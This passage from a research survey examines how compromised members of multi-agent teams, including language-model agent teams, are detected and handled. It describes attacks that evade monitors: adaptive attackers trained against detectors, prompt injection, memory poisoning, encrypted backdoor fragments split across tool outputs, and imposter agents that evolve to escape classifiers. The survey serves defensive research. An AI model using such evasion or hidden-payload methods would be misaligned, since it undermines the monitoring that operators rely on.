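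Teammates can similarly miss an attack when an agent acts on information that only it has. Suppose only one agent can see which of two landmarks, left or right, is empty, and each is empty half the time. If an attacker always sends the agent to the occupied landmark, its teammates still see it go left and right equally often. They might discover the mistake later, but the KTH detectors predict each action from what the observer has seen up to that moment and don't revise earlier scores. The same thing could have happened in foraging, where the agents' observations may be only weakly related.

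### Whether an ensemble helps

An adaptive attacker must meet more conditions to evade an ensemble, one for each teammate in KTH's worst-case test. An extra observer makes evasion harder only if it would detect something the others miss. Requiring several votes to raise an alarm helps the attacker, who can then alert one observer without raising one.

The evidence from image classification is discouraging. Assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the defences, He and colleagues tested three combinations of them and measured how much they had to change an image to evade each combination. They measured the change as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

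| Combination | Images | Compared with | Change needed without the combination | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | Colour reduction alone | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Small photographs | Colour reduction alone | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| A general classifier and many specialists | Handwritten digits | No defence | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three separate detectors, any of which can raise an alarm | Small photographs | No defence | 0.11 | 0.18 |

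The attacks succeeded against all three combinations. The specialists forced the attacker to make changes about 80% larger, and the three detectors about 60% larger, but He and colleagues judged that the altered images were still very close to the originals. Evading the feature squeezing combination on photographs took a smaller change than fooling colour reduction alone.

To find out why the three detectors added so little, He and colleagues built images to fool one detector and tried them on the other two. Images that fooled the first detector also fooled the third 96% of the time, but images that fooled the third fooled the first only 21% of the time and the second 18%. The detectors therefore had partly different weaknesses, but the ensemble still failed because an attacker who knows all three can search for an image that fools them together.

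*ATHENA* (2020) is more optimistic. It trains many classifiers, each on a differently transformed version of the images, and combines their outputs, for example by majority vote. It argues that two or three transformations rarely work against every type of attack, but that a large and varied set can, because different attacks succeed against different transformations. This is a good reason to expect protection from an attacker who has chosen one method in advance, but a weaker reason to expect it from an attacker who plans against the whole set.

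The illusory attacks are a later adaptive test of an ensemble, this time on agents. But Franzmeyer and colleagues did not test a single network alongside PEDM, so their results don't show whether using five networks made evasion harder. PEDM's score may even have made evasion easier, because an observation looks normal if it is close to just one of 1,000 sampled predictions.

KTH's 2025 results give limited evidence about combining different kinds of detectors. The adaptive attackers were trained with a penalty based on the Gaussian detector's score. In three of the four tasks, the interval-based detector's AUC was also 0.05 to 0.18 lower against these attackers than against the reward-minimising attacker. In the fourth task, Tag, it barely changed. Milder attacks may explain some of the drop, but it suggests that learning to evade one detector can considerably help an attacker evade another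 that monitors the same actions.

Unlike detectors that all examine the same image, observers in a team each see the world from a different position, and an attacker might find it much harder to look normal from every position at once. Testing this would require comparing one observer with several while the attacker trains against all of them, which neither KTH study did.

Lischke and colleagues left stealthier attacks on their LSTM ensemble to future work. KTH's 2025 comparison did not include the ensemble, and there seems to be no published adaptive test of it. Its predictors would do little to constrain an attacker who knew their fixed minimum probability, so most of the protection would have to come from the classifier, which was trained on attackers who were not trying to hide.

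## What a team can do after an alarm

An alarm stops an attack only if it leads to action. The LSTM ensemble passes its classifier's alarms to a human, and Murimi's traffic system can cut communication with flagged junctions. A team could also remove or replace the suspected agent, or switch the other agents to a fallback policy that relies less on it. Each of these responses has a drawback if the suspected agent turns out not to be compromised.

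Human review does the least harm when an alarm is false, because the healthy agent keeps working and the team loses only the reviewer's time. But a real attack continues during the review, and a 25-step episode may end before the reviewer decides. If the team ignores the suspect's messages, it loses any information that only that agent had. A fallback policy usually does the job less efficiently.

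When a team removes an agent, it can lose more than that agent's share of the work. In *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024) describe three agents with short-range communication chasing a prey. If the middle one fails, the other two lose contact and have to divide the task again. Their networks also receive inputs unlike those in training. Shi and colleagues therefore make agents fail at random moments during training and mark the failed agent in the others' inputs, so that the others learn how much attention to pay to it. This could help prepare a team to continue after it shuts down a suspect, but not to deal with a hijacked agent that keeps acting, because the failed agents in training cannot move, see or communicate.

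Reloading a clean copy of the agent's policy would keep the agent on the team, but it would not help if the attacker still controlled the agent's observations or intercepted its commands. *When Agents Go Rogue* proposes repairing a flagged language-model agent by shifting its internal activations back towards normal, which lets it keep its role. This needs access to the agent's network and can't stop an attacker who replaces actions after the network has chosen them.

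### When removal is worth it

Let $p$ be the probability that the flagged agent is compromised, $D$ the reward the team loses if a compromised agent stays, and $M$ the reward it loses by working without that member. Leaving the agent in place has an expected loss of $pD$, and removing it costs $M$ either way. Removal is therefore better than doing nothing when

$$p > \frac{M}{D}.$$

In this invented example, a healthy team earns 100 points per episode. It loses 60 points if an agent is compromised and 35 if an agent is missing. The fallback policy reduces the score by 15 points if the suspect is healthy and limits the loss to 45 if the suspect is compromised. A review uses staff time worth 2 points and takes a fifth of the episode. If the agent is compromised, the team then removes it, and the total loss is $2 + 0.2\times 60 + 0.8\times 35 = 42$ points.

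| Response | Loss if healthy | Loss if compromised | Expected loss, $p$ = 9% | $p$ = 60% | $p$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 60 | 5.4 | 36 | 54 |
| Review first | 2 | 42 | 5.6 | 26 | 38 |
| Fallback policy | 15 | 45 | 17.7 | 33 | 42 |
| Remove at once | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Removing a flagged agent is better than doing nothing only if $p$ is above 58%. In the earlier base-rate example, only 9% of alarms were real, and at that rate removing every flagged agent would lose the team over six times as much as ignoring the alarms. Review is the best choice when $p$ is between 10% and 82.5%. If no reviewer is available, the fallback policy is best when $p$ is between 50% and 67%.

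The decision to remove a flagged agent should depend on the probability that this agent is compromised, which can be much lower than the probability that the team is under attack. If a healthy teammate's reaction to an attack triggers the alarm, removing that teammate leaves the attacker in place and the team one healthy member short. The table leaves out this case, so it makes removal look better than it is.

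### Blocking the accuser as well as the accused

When agents monitor each other, the team may not know whom to believe. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule that robot swarms can use without working out which accusations are true. It relies on the assumption that a healthy robot never makes a false accusation, so if robot A accuses robot B, at least one of them is compromised. Each robot collects all the accusations, finds the largest possible set of accuser–accused pairs in which no robot appears twice, and ignores the observations of both robots in every pair.

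In the paper's example, two of seven robots report false sightings of a target. Three healthy robots accuse them, and the rule blocks both attackers and two of the accusers, one of which is the only robot that has seen the real target. The two blocked accusers still move with the swarm and pass on other robots' messages, so the team loses only what those two observe. Under the paper's assumption, the swarm never blocks more healthy robots than there are attackers.

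Learned detectors do not meet that assumption because they raise false alarms, and one false alarm between two healthy robots could block both. The rule also limits only the attackers' influence on what others believe. To stop harmful movement, a team has to intervene physically. Wardega and colleagues mention earlier work in which patrolling robots surround and obstruct a misbehaving one.

### Cutting communication between traffic lights

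Murimi tested a response of this kind with the BARD-MARL detector. When the detector flags junctions, the system sets the communication links between them and their neighbours to zero, without retraining the policies. Each junction can still use its own information.

The response improved traffic under some attacks but missed the success criteria that Murimi had set in advance for all conditions. In one test with random sensor noise, it did statistically significant harm. Murimi reports these results in an appendix as preliminary and does not claim that the response works reliably.

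The detector probably caused part of the harm. It was close to chance at finding junctions with random noise, so the system may have cut off many healthy ones. Even a correct cut does some harm, because neighbours lose information about incoming traffic and have to use their policies with fewer links than in training.

Cutting messages also leaves the attacker in control of the lights. If a compromised junction holds one direction on red, the queue grows and can block the next junction even if the two don't communicate. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) makes the general point that filtering messages cannot undo actions that have already changed the shared environment. Removing the agent prevents further harmful actions, but doesn't clear the queue or bring back a dead StarCraft unit.

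### Weighing messages instead of rejecting them

If the attacker can only tamper with messages, a team can reduce the damage without labelling any agent as compromised. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an "active defence" in which each agent estimates how reliable a message is and weights it accordingly. For example, an agent that has searched a location and found nothing has good reason to give little weight to a message that places the target there.

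Agent $i$ starts with a list of preferences $b_i$, one for each action, based on its own observations. A message from agent $j$ adds further preferences $g_{ij}$, multiplied by a reliability $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1:

$$v_i = b_i + \sum_{j\ne i} w_{ij}\,g_{ij}.$$

The agent then chooses action $k$ with a probability proportional to $e^{v_i[k]}$. Suppose its own preferences are 1 for left and 0 for right, and a false message adds 3 to its preference for right. With full weight, the message raises the probability of going right from 27% to 88%. With a weight of 0.1, the probability rises only to 33%.

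Yu and colleagues considered discarding suspicious messages but decided against it. A useful message contains something the receiver doesn't know, so the receiver can rarely be sure it is false, and there is no obvious threshold for rejecting it. They train the reliability estimator to recognise whether a message favours the action the agent would most likely have taken without tampering, so an honest but unhelpful message can count as unreliable.

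Yu and colleagues tested active defence on three tasks with five agents each, using four attacks that differed from the two in the estimator's training data. It performed best overall. One rival was an ensemble in which each agent makes decisions from several random subsets of its messages and follows the consensus. The ensemble gave some protection but performed poorly without an attack, because a consensus also suppresses information that only one teammate has. Active defence has a milder form of this weakness because messages with unique information are hard to judge, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

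### Policies that expect a traitor

Another approach is to train the whole team to cope with a hijacked member. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), some of whom also designed the adversarial minority influence attack, do this in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. They assume that an attacker controls at most one agent, chosen at the start of the episode, and can make it do anything. The other agents don't know which one it is, and their policies stay frozen.

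Each agent has a hidden type $\theta$, either cooperative or hostile, and the others update their beliefs about it as they watch. Given everything it has observed so far, $H$, an agent looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Big],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the attacker's policy and $V_\theta$ is the team's expected future reward. Earlier methods averaged over the types using only the probabilities known before the episode began. Li and colleagues proved that, as time goes to infinity, their solution does at least as well as that one against a worst-case attacker, because the beliefs converge to the truth. The theorem gives no such assurance for a 25-step episode. In practice, a neural network also has to estimate the beliefs, because an exact calculation would require the other agents' policies.

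In a simple matrix game, level-based foraging and a StarCraft battle, the trained teams earned close to the maximum possible under attack. They did about as well as teams that were told which agent was hostile, and lost little or nothing when there was no attack.

These policies contain a kind of detector, since each agent estimates how likely its teammates are to be hostile. The estimate changes the agent's behaviour gradually, without a threshold or an alarm.

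Kazari and Dán extended the idea to attackers who aren't trying to do the most damage possible. They grade attacks by severity,

$$\eta = \frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}},$$

where $V$ is the reward an ordinary team expects under the attack, $V_{\max}$ is its reward without one and $V_{\min}$ is its reward under the worst attack. They divide this scale into four levels and train the team against the worst attacker in each.

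The table shows win rates for a five-unit StarCraft team. Neither robust method was trained against these attackers. Two of the attackers also tried to behave normally, and the second of these gave normal behavior more weight. The last column is for a team that knew the type of attacker and had trained against it.

| Attacker | Ordinary team | Li and colleagues | Kazari and Dán | Attacker known |
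|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Minimises reward | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Somewhat stealthy | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Stealthier | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The method also helped in level-based foraging, the game in which an adaptive attacker usually escaped the 2023 KTH detector. With 1 as the normal score, it raised the team's score from 0.24 to 0.53 against the first stealthy attacker and from 0.35 to 0.59 against the second, though the team still lost much of its normal reward.

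Training took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training. Having more than one victim is also a serious problem, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of victims. A ten-unit StarCraft team trained for three victims had a win rate against reward-minimising attackers of 0.32 with two victims and 0 with three. Lee and colleagues also found that teams trained against attacks on one agent at a time remained vulnerable to their coordinated Wolfpack attack.

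### Learning under attack without finding the attacker

Sun and Wang study a team that keeps learning while it is under attack. A central controller plans an action for every agent, and an unknown but fixed group of compromised agents sees the plan and may replace the actions planned for its members. The controller observes the state, its plan and the reward, but never learns which agents are compromised or what they did.

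The goal is to find a plan that holds up against the worst possible replacement. If $W(\pi_k)$ is the reward that the policy in episode $k$ guarantees in the worst case, and $v^\star$ is the best guarantee any policy can offer, the total shortfall over $K$ episodes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(v^\star-W(\pi_k)\big).$$

Sun and Wang proved that their algorithm keeps the expected shortfall below

$$\tilde O\big(H^2S\sqrt{AK}\big)+\mathbb{E}[D_K],$$

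where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The first term grows with the square root of $K$, so its share per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

The term $D_K$ measures how much milder the actual attacks were than the worst possible ones, and no algorithm can avoid it in general. Suppose two plans earn the same reward while the attacker does nothing, but one of them would earn far less under attack. The controller can't learn which one from the rewards, even if it knows which agent is compromised, so an attacker who waits can leave the team with the fragile plan.

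The guarantee is far from practical use. For a task with 25 steps, 100 states and 125 joint actions, the bound with its printed constants is too loose to be useful until the team has played more than ten trillion episodes. The algorithm also relies on a planning step that Sun and Wang have no efficient method for.

### Detection or robustness

An operator who receives an alarm knows that something is wrong and, if the alarm identifies the right agent, where to look. The operator can then repair the agent, close the security hole and check other systems for the same intrusion. Without detection, a robust team may keep working well with a hijacked member for months while the attacker uses that agent for something else, such as collecting information.

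Robust policies have no alarm threshold for an attacker to stay below, and they can't remove a healthy agent by mistake. They can also respond before the evidence is strong enough for an alarm. But their protection depends on the attacks used in training, and an attacker who knows the policies can look for an attack they handle badly.

If a robust policy doesn't reduce performance in normal play, as in the StarCraft results above, the team has little reason to wait for an alarm before using it. In the invented example, suppose a robust policy cut the damage from a hijacked agent from 60 points to 30. Removing the agent would then be a bad choice even if the team were certain it was the culprit, because a missing agent loses the team 35 points. Detection would still help the team decide which agent to repair or replace.

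No published study seems to compare the two approaches on equal terms. The closest is Kazari and Dán's comparison with a team that knows its attacker. In all four of their main tasks, that knowledge helped more against the first stealthy attacker than against the reward-minimising one. Detectors are also least likely to catch stealthy attackers. But the informed team never had to wait for an alarm or deal with a false one, and it had trained against the exact attack it faced.

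Correctly identifying the attacker may not be enough without that training. When Kazari and Dán gave their robust StarCraft team the attacker's true identity and severity level in place of its own estimates, its win rate against the unfamiliar reward-minimising attacker fell from 0.72 to 0.34. They explain that the severity level does not reveal how an attacker will behave. A fair comparison would give one team a detector and a trained response, give another a robust policy, and let attackers adapt to each. It would also count the reward lost to false alarms in episodes without an attack.

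## Detecting compromised members in teams of language-model agents

Agents in a team of language models work together by exchanging text. One might search for documents, another might pick out the relevant facts, and a third might write the answer. Detectors that predict a teammate's next action are hard to apply to such a team, because each action is a message that may run to hundreds of words, and an uncompromised agent could equally well send many differently worded messages. Normal behaviour also changes with the task, since the same agents may solve a maths problem one day and search a database the next.

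Attackers need less access than before because they can hide instructions in something an agent reads (prompt injection), falsify the output of a tool it uses, or plant false records in its memory. Signing messages doesn't protect against these attacks because a compromised agent can sign its own messages (*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, 2026).

Honest agents also make many mistakes. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had teams built on five language models solve puzzles modelled on escape rooms. Nobody attacked the teams, yet 19.7% of 17,180 actions were wrong, so a detector that reacted to every wrong action would often accuse honest agents. The researchers then tested 25 detectors on these errors. The detectors relied heavily on labelled examples, varied in performance with the underlying language model, and had particular trouble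 with errors that caused later ones.

### Comparing an agent's activations with normal ones

The detector in *When Agents Go Rogue*, called AcMAS, ignores what agents write and examines their activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it works. It has four steps:

1. The team works without an attack. For each response, the detector records the activations $h$ in the language model's final layer at the last token (a word or part of a word) it generates.
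2. It scales each recorded list of numbers to length 1 and averages them. The result, $\mu$, is the normal prototype.
3. In use, it measures how far each new response diverges from the prototype:

$$\delta = 1-\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\cdot\mu.$$

4. It flags the agent if $\delta$ exceeds a threshold, usually 0.12.

If the prototype's length is close to 1, this threshold allows an angle of about 28 degrees between a response and the prototype. The prototype is shorter when benign responses point in different directions, and the average divergence of the responses used to build it is $1-\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. If half of the benign responses point one way and the other half point at right angles to them, every response has a divergence of 0.5 and triggers an alarm. The method therefore works only if healthy agents have similar activations, whatever their roles.

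In a synchronous team, all agents work in rounds. After each round, the detector moves the prototype towards the average $\bar h$ of the scaled activations it has just judged normal:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,\mu_{\text{old}} + 0.3\,\bar h.$$

After three updates, only 34% of the prototype still comes from the original benign runs, so an undetected attacker could influence it fairly quickly.

In an asynchronous team, agents work whenever they have a task, so there are no common rounds. The detector checks only the agents currently working and keeps the prototype fixed.

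### Detection rates and false alarms

The researchers tested AcMAS on five sets of tasks. They injected misleading text into common-sense questions and maths problems, manipulated tool outputs, and poisoned agents' memories in two question-answering tasks. In one example, three agents had to name the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. A false memory placed J. R. R. Tolkien's birth in England, and the team answered "England" instead of "South Africa".

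The main comparison used the open language model gpt-oss-20b and included two detectors that examine the messages between agents, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. These are the averages over the five sets of tasks:

| Detector | Recall, synchronous | False positives, synchronous | Recall, asynchronous | False positives, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 94% | 5% | 93% | 6% |
| G-Safeguard | 80% | 23% | 51% | 48% |
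| BlindGuard | 61% | 33% | 39% | 55% |

AcMAS performed far better than BlindGuard, especially in asynchronous teams, where BlindGuard flagged healthy agents more often than compromised ones. Two simpler graph-based detectors did worse than BlindGuard in most tests. AcMAS kept its accuracy above 97% with four different language models and in teams of 8 to 80 agents.

A false positive rate of 5% is still high for a team, because a healthy team of eight would have at least one false alarm in about a third of its rounds if errors were independent. With these error rates, the published precision of 94% to 96% in synchronous teams implies that about half of the scored cases were compromised, although the researchers attacked at most 40% of the agents. Perhaps they also counted agents that others had misled. If only one agent in ten were compromised, precision would be about 69%.

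The detector may also have detected a difference in instructions rather than corrupted reasoning. In the published example of a memory attack, the compromised agent has different standing instructions from the healthy ones, including an order to convince the others of its answer, and this alone could make its activations differ. A fairer test would give some healthy agents the same instructions along with true information.

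AcMAS learns its prototype without attacks, but the researchers chose the threshold using labelled attacks. The choice wasn't delicate, because F1 stayed above 0.92 for thresholds from 0.10 to 0.14. Changing the task was a much bigger problem. With a prototype built from 100 benign runs on common-sense questions, AcMAS flagged every healthy agent when the team switched to tool use or to one of the memory tasks. The table shows the false positive rate as the researchers added benign runs from the new task:

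| Benign runs added | Tool use | Memory task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 19% |
| 200 | 16% | 7% |
| 300 | 7% | 6% |

These were the two largest task changes among the five sets, so smaller changes may do less harm. The researchers suggest replacing the old prototype with a new one built from 50 to 100 runs. This takes little data, but someone has to notice that the task has changed and be sure that the new runs are clean.

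Updating the prototype seems to improve detection in synchronous teams. Without updates, F1 on one memory task fell from 0.95 to 0.87. Yet the asynchronous version, which never updates the prototype, reached 0.93 on the same task, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

They report that repairing flagged agents by shifting their activations towards the prototype almost completely undid the attacks. On common-sense questions, accuracy was 98.9% without an attack, 16.1% under attack and 98.6% with repair. Isolating the agents that G-Safeguard flagged raised accuracy under attack to only 78.9%. It isn't clear how the repair achieves this, because at full strength the published formula replaces an agent's final-layer activations with the prototype, which doesn't depend on the question and can't contain the answer.

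### Detectors that use the graph of messages

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard treat the team as a graph, with agents as points and the channels between them as links. A separate language model turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A neural network then assesses each agent based on what it wrote and how that relates to the other agents' messages. This kind of monitor needs all the text and a record of who sent what to whom, but not access to the agents' own networks. It can therefore monitor commercial models available only through an online service, which AcMAS cannot do.

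*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on conversations with labelled attackers. After each round, the detector estimates the probability that each agent is compromised and cuts the outgoing links of those it flags. One version was trained on teams of eight agents and applied without retraining to teams of 20 to 80. In the team of 65, the share of agents behaving maliciously or incorrectly after three rounds fell from 51% to 12%.

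The detector also worked in teams arranged as chains, trees, stars and random networks, and on language models other than the one used for training. The results were less consistent for tool attacks. In all four arrangements of teams built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with the defence than without it. In the chain, for example, the share rose from 21% to 29%.

*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to detect compromised agents without labelled attacks. It uses normal conversations and creates artificial anomalies by adding random noise to the numbers that represent some of the messages. The network combines each agent's message with the average of its neighbours' messages and the average for the whole team, and learns to place normal agents close together and the artificial anomalies far from them. An agent's suspicion score depends on how little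 it resembles the rest of the team, so the method assumes that most members are healthy. An honest agent with an unusual role might also look suspicious.

G-Safeguard did much better when it had trained on the kind of attack it was tested on. Against poisoned memories in a common-sense task, its AUC averaged 0.95 over the four team arrangements, compared with 0.75 for BlindGuard. When Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard only on prompt injection and tested it on the same memory attack, its AUC fell to 0.61, while BlindGuard's was 0.76.

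In these tests, exactly three agents were compromised, and each detector flagged the three most suspicious agents. Like Murimi's detector, these detectors would flag agents even in a healthy team, so the tests do not measure a false alarm rate for teams that are not under attack. If only one agent were compromised, at least two of the three flags would be wrong.

Averaging a whole message into one list of numbers can hide a short malicious instruction. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore gave their detector, XG-Guard, a score for the whole message and another for its individual tokens. Both measure the distance from the average of the current conversation, so the standard of normal behaviour changes with the topic. The detector puts the two scores on a common scale and combines them as

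$$s = s_{\text{message}} + c\,s_{\text{token}},$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the two kinds of score. Suppose an agent's message score is 1 and its token score is 2. If the two kinds of score usually agree and $c$ is 0.6, the total is 2.2. If they tend to disagree and $c$ is −0.4, the total is only 0.2.

This prevents a few odd words from distorting the result, but it makes the message score decisive. If an attack showed only in a few words, the two scores might disagree, and the detector would then discount the evidence that the token score was meant to add.

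The table compares the four detectors:

| Detector | What it must see | Labelled attacks | Transfer | Ensemble or single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | Each agent's activations | Used to set the threshold | Doesn't depend on team structure; needs a new prototype for each language model and after a large change of task | Single prototype per language model |
| G-Safeguard | All messages and links | Needed for training | Good for new team sizes and structures, poor for a new kind of attack | Single graph network |
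| BlindGuard | All messages and links | Not needed | Moderate for different attacks and structures | Single network |
| XG-Guard | All messages, their tokens and links | Not needed | Adjusts to each conversation's topic | Two scores from one jointly trained system |

None of these is an ensemble of separately trained detectors. *INFA-Guard* (2026) comes somewhat closer because it uses parallel graph networks that specialise in different stages of a conversation. It also distinguishes the original attackers from the agents they have misled, so a team can block the attackers and restore the misled agents.

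### When every agent behaves normally

An attacker can use a team without making any agent misbehave. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which several compromised tools each add an encrypted piece of a program to their normal output. The agents ignore the pieces and finish their work, and a component outside the team later assembles and runs the program.

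Detectors that looked for bad behaviour failed. One ready-made safety model flagged 92% of all runs, whether or not the attack had succeeded. Anomaly detectors trained only on clean runs also did badly. None reached an AUC of 0.7, because averaging over a whole run diluted signs that appeared in only one or two steps.

Gradient boosting, an ensemble of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, gave the best early-warning results. Trained on labelled runs, it caught 99.5% of successful attacks, typically with 12 steps left in the run. It also flagged 1.1% of the runs that contained no piece of the program.

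The false positive rate was 27.6% across all runs labelled safe, but these included failed attacks, in which the tools planted pieces of a program that then did not assemble. Together with the 1.1% rate, this implies that the detector flagged about 80% of the failed attacks. An operator would probably want to know about them, so 1.1% is the better guide to how often the detector would raise a needless alarm.

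The detector relied mainly on the unusual look of encrypted text. When the researchers rewrote the pieces as ordinary words, detection fell to between 44% and 65% at a false positive rate of about 1%, depending on whether the detector could use the length of the text.

Thresholds also transferred badly. A version trained on teams using online services and tested on teams searching a database had an AUC of 0.864 but an F1 score of 0. It still ranked most attacked runs as more suspicious than normal ones, but its threshold was misplaced, much as AcMAS's was after a change of task.

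### Several detectors at once

No published study seems to have combined several different detectors to find hijacked members of a language-model team and reported the false alarms. The closest evidence from 2026 concerns inputs or single agents.

*CAITLYN* (2026) tested detectors of injected instructions. An ensemble that ran each detector separately flagged 6.8% of harmless inputs. Merging the detectors' instructions into two calls to a language model, either of which could flag an input, cut this to 3.2% and lowered recall by at most 2.2 percentage points on any of the four sets of attacks. A single merged call flagged 1.6% of harmless inputs, but it caught fewer attacks than the ensemble on two of the four sets.

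*AgentShield* (2026) combines decoy tools, which an agent should have no reason to use, with checks on the values an agent passes to real tools. It caught 90.7% to 100% of successful attacks on commercial models and raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs. All of those runs used one small model, whose true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

Combining detectors can also bring little benefit. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for agents that wrongly report success through honest failure rather than hijacking. A weighted blend of a tree-based detector and a language-model judge raised AUC from 0.834 to 0.855. When the tree-based detector was set to flag 10% of runs, half of its flags were false.

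### Whether agents should judge each other

A team of language models can also discuss which member seems suspicious. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) tested this on teams of four agents that discussed each chess move and then voted. In some games, one agent was an imposter that argued for weak moves.

The researchers either warned the agents that an imposter might be present or used an outside detector, a small language model that read the discussion and silently expelled any agent it considered more likely than not to be the imposter. The table shows the team's median advantage at the end of 20 games, where 100 points are worth one pawn:

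| | No defence | Agents warned | Outside detector expels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imposter | +198 | +46.5 | Not tested |
| Strongest imposter | −284.5 | +145 | +262 |

Warning the agents about an imposter helped when there was one, but made the team's play about one and a half pawns worse when there wasn't. Honest agents accused each other, and some even concluded that they were the imposter. The agents in KTH's simulated teams also watch each other, but they should avoid this problem because their detectors are separate networks that don't affect how the agents act.

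The outside detector flagged the strongest imposters in only 34% of their turns, but one detection was enough to remove an imposter for the rest of the game. It expelled the imposter in 89% of games, after seven moves on average, and expelled one honest agent across all 20 games. Le Mercier and colleagues did not test expulsion in teams without an imposter. When they showed the detector's scores to such teams, the detector nearly always gave every agent a 0% chance of being the imposter, so wrongful expulsions would probably be rare.

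Showing agents the scores was itself harmful, lowering the advantage from +198 to +93. Some agents took a teammate's low score as proof of competence. Honest agents who had backed the best move against the majority gave in 85% of the time when they saw the scores, compared with 31% when they didn't.

Simple detectors soon became useless against imposters that adapted to them. A classifier based on pairs of words had an F1 score of 0.99 on early imposters but 0.02 on later ones that had evolved to evade detection. The small language model scored 0.62 on the later ones. Le Mercier and colleagues had trained it to adjust quickly, and 20 labelled examples of a new strategy raised its F1 score by 0.19 on average. Ten of those examples have to come from known imposters, so someone must first catch the new kind of attacker by other means.
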